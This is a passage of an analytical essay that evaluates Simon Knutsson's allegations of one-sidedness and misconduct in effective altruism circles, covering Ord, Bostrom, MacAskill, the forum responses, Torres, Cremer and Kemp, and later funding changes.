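Ord also writes that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. In a reply first written in 2016, Knutsson quotes several who did or came close. Arrhenius and Bykvist, Knutsson's doctoral supervisors, described themselves in 1995 as "members of the negative utilitarian family". J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian" in 1963, and Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" in 2003. Ord's own definition includes utilitarians who merely give suffering more weight, so Arrhenius and Bykvist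 are enough to prove him wrong. He is closer to the truth about strict negative utilitarianism. Watkins also thought some things were bad that need not involve suffering, and Knutsson allows that the strict version may lack mainstream support.

Knutsson also disputes the argument about thresholds. He replies that a threshold can be vague, just as no single hair separates bald people from everyone else. Alternatively, the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If it could never exceed 1 million units, happiness could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never 2 million, and the badness of suffering would not have to jump at any point. Knutsson concedes that Ord may have meant to cover this possibility. Philosophers had discussed such views in print before 2013, but Ord does not direct his readers to that debate.

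Ord's most serious omission is the replacement argument. He tells his friends about the world destruction objection but not about this similar objection to the utilitarianism he finds attractive. A reader choosing between the two theories would need to know both objections.

In Ord's favour, he is open about trying to persuade people, and he links to a defence of the threshold view by David Pearce. He also recommends alternatives he does not accept, such as giving priority to the worst off, so the essay does more than promote his own theory. But his friends had no easy way to check an Oxford philosopher's report of what other philosophers think. The essay also reached far more people than his friends. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* describes it as apparently quite influential and often cited.

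### Did these texts need to be balanced?

A critic on the EA Forum replied that people normally put their own and like-minded work on a syllabus. The critic added that academic standards did not apply, because CEA's syllabus was not for an actual academic course and Ord's essay was not a journal article. An anonymous commenter, writing as an academic, disagreed and said that academics should represent the views they reject as fairly as those they support. Knutsson thinks balance matters even more in texts for students and the general public than in texts for professional philosophers, who can tell what is missing.

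The critic has a good point about Ord's essay and the philanthropist's reading list, since people may recommend what they believe. The point is weaker for the syllabus, which CEA offered to university teachers for use "in part or wholly", although lecturers could add work by critics. The point does not apply to the *Health Security* paper. The Global Priorities Institute's *Global Priorities Research* describes a later graduate course that covers arguments for and against longtermism.

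It is harder to say whether CEA and FHI were unusually one-sided, because Knutsson discusses examples he happened to notice and says he never looked for problems systematically. Some of the examples also come from the same people. Schubert co-wrote the report for diplomats and probably the syllabus, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie co-wrote both of the 2017 publications. The overlap fits Knutsson's picture of a small circle, but it also means that not all of his examples are independent cases.

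The lack of a comparison with other fields matters here too, because researchers in a small field have few people to cite besides their colleagues. If people at FHI had written 60 per cent of the relevant papers on a question, they would probably get about 60 per cent of the citations even without favouritism.

A fair study would collect everything that CEA and FHI published on the value of the future over a set period and compare it with similar texts from other groups with firm moral views, including suffering-focused ones. People who did not know each text's source could then count how often authors cite colleagues, relative to those colleagues' share of the literature, and how often authors who rely on a disputed moral premise cite someone who rejects it. The second count would test Knutsson's complaint better, because authors can have good reasons to cite colleagues but seldom have a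 good reason to hide a disagreement. For syllabuses, researchers could start with Wise's list, which includes courses at St Andrews, York, Stanford and many other universities.

Authors could fix part of the problem without waiting for such a study. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk studies, recommends that scholars openly acknowledge the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses. A sentence in the *Health Security* paper acknowledging the assumption that extra happy lives are good would have answered much of Knutsson's objection to it. Knutsson returned to neglected work on the subject in an essay he posted in April 2024, *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*.

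### Bostrom's national record

Bostrom's CV contained the line "Undergraduate performance set national record in Sweden", which also used to appear on the landing page of his website. Knutsson studied in Sweden and had never heard of such records. Five days after publishing his essay, he called the University of Gothenburg, and the person he reached did not know of any either. He also wrote to Bostrom the same day.

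Knutsson quotes the reply with Bostrom's permission. Bostrom explained that the record was for the number of courses he took at once, which he remembered as equal to about three and a half full-time programmes. He had asked other ambitious students about the heaviest load they had heard of, and the next highest was so much lower that he thought his own was probably a record. He added that this was more than 25 years ago and that his memory might be wrong.

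Knutsson answered that nobody could know this without checking what a vast number of students had done at many universities over many years. He asked whether Bostrom would change the CV, but does not report any promise to do so. In the latest version of the essay, from July 2022, he still describes the line as part of the CV.

The line was misleading, although Bostrom may well be right in guessing that he took more courses at once than any other student in Sweden. "Performance" suggests results rather than workload, and "set national record" suggests that someone had compared students across the country. Bostrom's own explanation supports neither suggestion. The line has little bearing on whether anyone suppressed ideas about the future.

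### MacAskill as cofounder, and the ghostwriter

The cover of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* and his profiles on the TED and *Guardian* websites call him a cofounder of the effective altruism movement. Knutsson disagrees because, as he remembers it, a community with the same basic ideas existed around GiveWell when he volunteered there in 2008 and 2009. He remembers MacAskill in 2010 as a student who commented on GiveWell's blog. He accepts that MacAskill did a lot to build the movement and may have helped to create its brand, but says that giving a new name to something that already exists does not make someone its founder.

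One commenter on the EA Forum replied that MacAskill cofounded the particular set of ideas and practices that now guide the community, not the general idea of doing as much good as possible. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes a five-hour conversation between MacAskill and Ord in 2009, after which MacAskill helped Ord found Giving What We Can, whose members give 10 per cent of their earnings to effective charities. Ough calls the meeting a crucial moment in the development of effective altruism.

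Knutsson's memories and Ough's account are compatible. GiveWell's supporters were there earlier, and MacAskill helped start one of the organisations from which the movement grew. The word "cofounder" also allows for other founders. It might give GiveWell's early supporters too little credit, but it is an ordinary description of what MacAskill did, and Knutsson's evidence does not show that using it was dishonest.

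The ghostwriting claim was partly a mistake. In the first version of his essay, Knutsson cited and published a private message in which he understood Stafforini to say that he had written part of *Doing Good Better*, which names only MacAskill as author. Stafforini replied the same day, 16 October 2019, that he had meant text for the website, particularly a list of errata. He said that the only other writing he had done for MacAskill was drafting some private correspondence, and that he had not written any part of the book or of MacAskill's papers or other published works.

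Knutsson added the reply to the essay, acknowledged that the message could reasonably mean what Stafforini said it meant, and apologised. He still wants to know whether anyone else has written texts under MacAskill's name, but he offers no evidence that anyone has.

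## How the essay was received and used

Public discussion of Knutsson's essay began the day after he published it, when someone else posted a link on the EA Forum and described the essay as being about "ghostwriting and other misleading/dishonest behavior in EA". The description left out the grant and the guidelines and put ghostwriting first, although Knutsson called that charge less important and had already partly withdrawn it. The post has 8 points and 24 comments, so forum members were more willing to argue about it than to recommend it. One of them asked the others to comment instead of just downvoting, since Knutsson was alleging that people suppressed dissent.

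### Hurford's objections

Peter Hurford, an active effective altruist, made the fullest case against the essay in *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*. He wrote that he fully supported criticising the movement, but he called the essay "a trumped up and petty drama piece". He went through the charges, from the guidelines to the CV, and judged the conduct they described to be reasonable or ordinary.

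Hurford's more serious complaints were about Knutsson's method. He wrote that Knutsson had made almost no attempt to verify his claims and had not given the people he accused a chance to respond. Hurford did not believe that Knutsson was risking his life by writing the essay, and he called that excuse for not checking more "irresponsible and lazy". Another comment objected to the publication of confidential correspondence.

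An anonymous commenter replied that MacAskill had profiled Hurford in the online magazine Quartz and in *Doing Good Better*, where Hurford's choice of career opens a chapter. Hurford answered that he had been in the right place at the right time. He said he rarely dealt with MacAskill and had nothing to gain by helping him or to lose by criticising him. The profiles were worth disclosing, but they have no bearing on whether Knutsson checked his facts, which anyone could judge from the essay.

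Someone else asked the anonymous commenter whether it was acceptable to damage the reputations of individuals and of negative utilitarians as a group without taking the time to do it properly. This should have worried Knutsson, who wanted people to take pessimistic views more seriously.

Other commenters were also critical. One found nothing shocking in the accusations and thought several of them showed Knutsson's naivety. Another was partial to negative utilitarianism and disliked Ord's essay against it, but saw nothing dishonest in Ord writing it. A third generally favoured public criticism of the movement's organisations but found Knutsson's essay long-winded and not especially compelling. That commenter thought a better researched piece on the same themes, at one-third the length, could have been valuable.

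The advice to shorten the essay was good, since a shorter version could have kept to the guidelines, the grant and EAF's contacts with other writers. Commenters instead spent much of the thread on Bostrom's CV and Ord's essay. Two of them defended the guidelines in a sentence or less, and only Knutsson, who later posted updates, brought up Open Philanthropy.

### Knutsson's defence of his method

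Knutsson accepts that people should research their accusations before making them, and that he could have asked Bostrom about the CV first. He gives several reasons for not doing so. He did not expect an honest conversation with many of the people he criticised, and he would have had to check whatever they told him. In 2018 he had shared an earlier, substantially different version with some of them, including the people who wrote EAF's guidelines. He also doubted that he had time for more research and feared he would never publish if he tried to do it all. He thinks writers may publish impressions on less evidence if they label them as impressions.

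His other reason was fear. He writes that a philosopher had once posed a threat of lethal violence to him and that, when he worked in politics, someone had e-mailed him about strangling him. He worried that a stranger who cared enormously about filling the future with value might see him as an obstacle and kill him, though he did not think anyone he named would. Asking questions before publication might have alerted such a person, whereas publishing quickly would leave less reason to silence him. He admits this may sound paranoid.

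Outsiders cannot judge how much danger Knutsson was in, but his fear explains only some of what he did, since he had already shown people a draft in 2018. Fear might justify publishing before asking questions, but not accusing someone on the basis of an ambiguous message. Nobody could have answered his main charge when he shared the 2018 draft, because EAF did not write its guidelines until March 2019. EAF's managers did hear his objections from him in July, three months before the essay appeared.

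The replies Knutsson eventually received are the best test of Hurford's complaint. Stafforini and Bostrom both replied within two days, so two short messages before publication would have spared MacAskill a false accusation and made the point about the CV more precise. Open Philanthropy and EAF declined to answer. A chance to reply would therefore have improved the weaker parts of the essay but probably left the main part much as it was.

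The objection about confidentiality is also stronger for the weaker material, Stafforini's private messages about his work for MacAskill, than for the guidelines. The public had a good reason to know about the guidelines, and EAF published them itself two months later. Knutsson had less reason to publish the messages, especially as he had misread one of them. He agrees that people should not normally share such messages but makes an exception for exposing possible corruption.

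Knutsson's hedges, such as "I suspect", help only people who read the essay itself, because anyone who shares a link or quotes a line can leave them out and make his guesses look like findings.

Knutsson reports that private reactions were mixed. Some people found his points weak or thought he was behaving badly. Others called some of the behaviour he described "totally unacceptable" or manipulative. One philosopher had no opinion on the behind-the-scenes activities, another thought they sounded corrupt, and another compared these circles to a sect. Knutsson gives no names and does not say how many people responded. The people he quotes were reacting to his description of events, so their reactions are not separate evidence that it was accurate.

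### Torres and the "Oxford-style" draft

Émile Torres, one of longtermism's harshest critics, was more receptive to the essay. In the September 2022 Salon article *Selling “longtermism”*, Torres argued that effective altruists market their ideas strategically and hide the parts that might put people off. Torres linked Knutsson's "detailed critique" to this theme. The article also quoted Knutsson's 2021 comparison of people in effective altruism to politicians, in which he said that some seemed "willing to say whatever will achieve their goals", whether or not they believed it.

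This is an opinion about character, and Torres used it without mentioning the grant or the guidelines. That was a missed opportunity, because the guidelines are better evidence of strategic communication than most of what Torres cites. One of Torres's examples is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill weighed two definitions of longtermism: that we should be particularly concerned with how the long-run future goes, or that it should concern us most. MacAskill found the second more convincing but preferred the first, partly because more of the public would find it attractive. He was thinking about persuasion, but he explained his reasoning on a public forum, whereas readers of texts written under the guidelines had no such explanation in 2019.

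Like Knutsson, Torres guesses at motives. MacAskill said he had no space in his book *What We Owe the Future* to discuss how many digital minds might exist and how well off they might be. Torres suspects that MacAskill feared the subject would sound too strange, but offers no direct evidence.

Many effective altruists distrust Torres. One forum member accused Torres of bending the truth. A former CEA employee complained that Torres had spent months collecting reports of censorship but described only one actual incident, the deletion of a Facebook post in 2013. Carla Zoe Cremer, herself a critic of the movement, was more measured, writing as CarlaZoeC that many of Torres's arguments are not rigorous enough to sway her but often start from a point worth developing. A quotation in Salon brought Knutsson's views to a wider public but probably did little to persuade people who had already stopped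 listening to Torres.

On 29 December 2022 Knutsson (2022) posted a draft essay on the results of what he calls "Oxford-style" effective altruism. He thanks Torres and Magnus Vinding for comments on earlier versions. He lists four characteristics of this style:

- Traditional total utilitarianism or something similar.
- A focus on the far future, especially on colonising space and creating vast amounts of value there.
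- A focus on gaining influence, money and contacts, including among students and the rich.
- A belief that the ends justify the means, and unethical behaviour that goes with it.

In 2019 Knutsson described troubling incidents and asked others to investigate. By 2022 he was treating misconduct as part of what defines the group. Under the group's fourth characteristic, he mentions that some people call the behaviour "corrupt" and "manipulative", and refers readers to the 2019 essay. Both words appear there among the anonymous private reactions, so he seems to be supporting his description of the group with people's responses to his earlier description of it.

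The draft mainly considers what would have happened without the Oxford philosophers. Knutsson points out that the World Bank published a systematic assessment of the value for money of health measures in 1993, and that GiveWell was recommending charities before Giving What We Can existed. He argues that altruistic people would generally have found such work anyway. He suggests that the Oxford style drew some of them away from preventing present-day suffering and towards the far future, and that bad behaviour associated with it put others off altogether.

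Both effects are possible, but Knutsson gives no figures for either. His examples show that effective giving began before the Oxford groups, but they don't show how fast it would have grown without them. The philosophers may also have persuaded people to give who would otherwise have given little or nothing. To weigh these effects, someone would have to find out what members did with their money and careers before joining, and compare the members with similar people who never joined. Knutsson also sets aside the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, although its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

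### Cremer and Kemp's experience

Cremer, then a research scholar at FHI, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, described similar pressures when they released *Democratising Risk* in late 2021. They criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. In the 2024 book chapter version, they argue that this approach depends on ethical theories such as utilitarianism and longtermism, and so defines a risk to everyone by values most people do not hold. Knutsson complains that the same outlook crowds out pessimists. Cremer and Kemp call for more democracy but don't defend pessimism.

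In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them. She wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication and had said in private that researchers who criticised central figures might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she did not know whether this fear was justified, and that many other effective altruists had helped to improve the paper. She did not name the people who had tried to prevent publication, so outsiders cannot check what they said.

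Several funders replied in the thread. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A funder whom others addressed as Nick promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' displeasure "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker in the movement, also offered money for critiques. These answers were better than those Knutsson got in 2019, but it is easier to express general goodwill towards critics than to answer questions about a particular grant, as he had asked funders to do then.

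Cremer later agreed that she had seen no evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and said her own experience of people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was concerned that researchers with influence over younger colleagues' jobs and grants had believed the fear was justified and acted on it. A large funder can therefore discourage criticism without wanting to. Knutsson's main case is different, because Open Philanthropy had publicly said it wanted EAF to change its emphasis.

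Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reception. One found it poorly argued and too broad, and wrote that funders have a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong arguments that would cause harm if believed. Others answered that people should argue against bad ideas rather than suppress them. When someone cited methods for making biological weapons, a commenter replied that these were more like instructions than arguments. The same distinction counts against EAF's advice on pessimism, because a forecast that the future will be bad doesn't give anyone the means to cause extinction. EAF could reply that it might give someone a motive.

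Torres connects the two cases. In December 2020 Cremer was invited to work on an early draft by Torres and Kemp. Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, says she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, expected a difficult collaboration and found that Torres had already published much of the draft separately. They also worried that effective altruists would dismiss anything with Torres's name on it. She calls the finished paper entirely different. Despite this connection, her account of the pressure is first-hand and does not rely on Knutsson's. She also reports that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication, but that MacAskill's team never followed up on the reforms she had proposed to him.

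In January 2023 about ten effective altruists jointly cited Cremer and Kemp's experience as evidence of a chilling effect, in which people withhold deep criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. A sceptic asked what other major critiques had led to serious personal consequences for their authors, and pointed to their own published critique of GiveWell. The group replied that there would naturally be few examples, because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. This is a fair answer, but it also means that a shortage of examples cannot show whether the effect exists. The group added that several commenters had described keeping quiet for this reason. An anonymous survey of researchers, including those who had left the field, would better show how common this is.

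### The institutions since then

In April 2024 Oxford closed FHI, one of the two institutions at the centre of Knutsson's complaint about citations. Good Ventures has remained the largest funding partner of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas of work, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unwelcome surprise. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), TimothyTelleenLawton publicised a claim by Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that Good Ventures' concern for its reputation limits what Open Philanthropy can fund. Open Philanthropy disputed his account. Other large donors to work on existential risk include Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who all made their fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency. Researchers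 who lose Good Ventures' support can therefore apply elsewhere, but much of the money still comes from a few very rich people.
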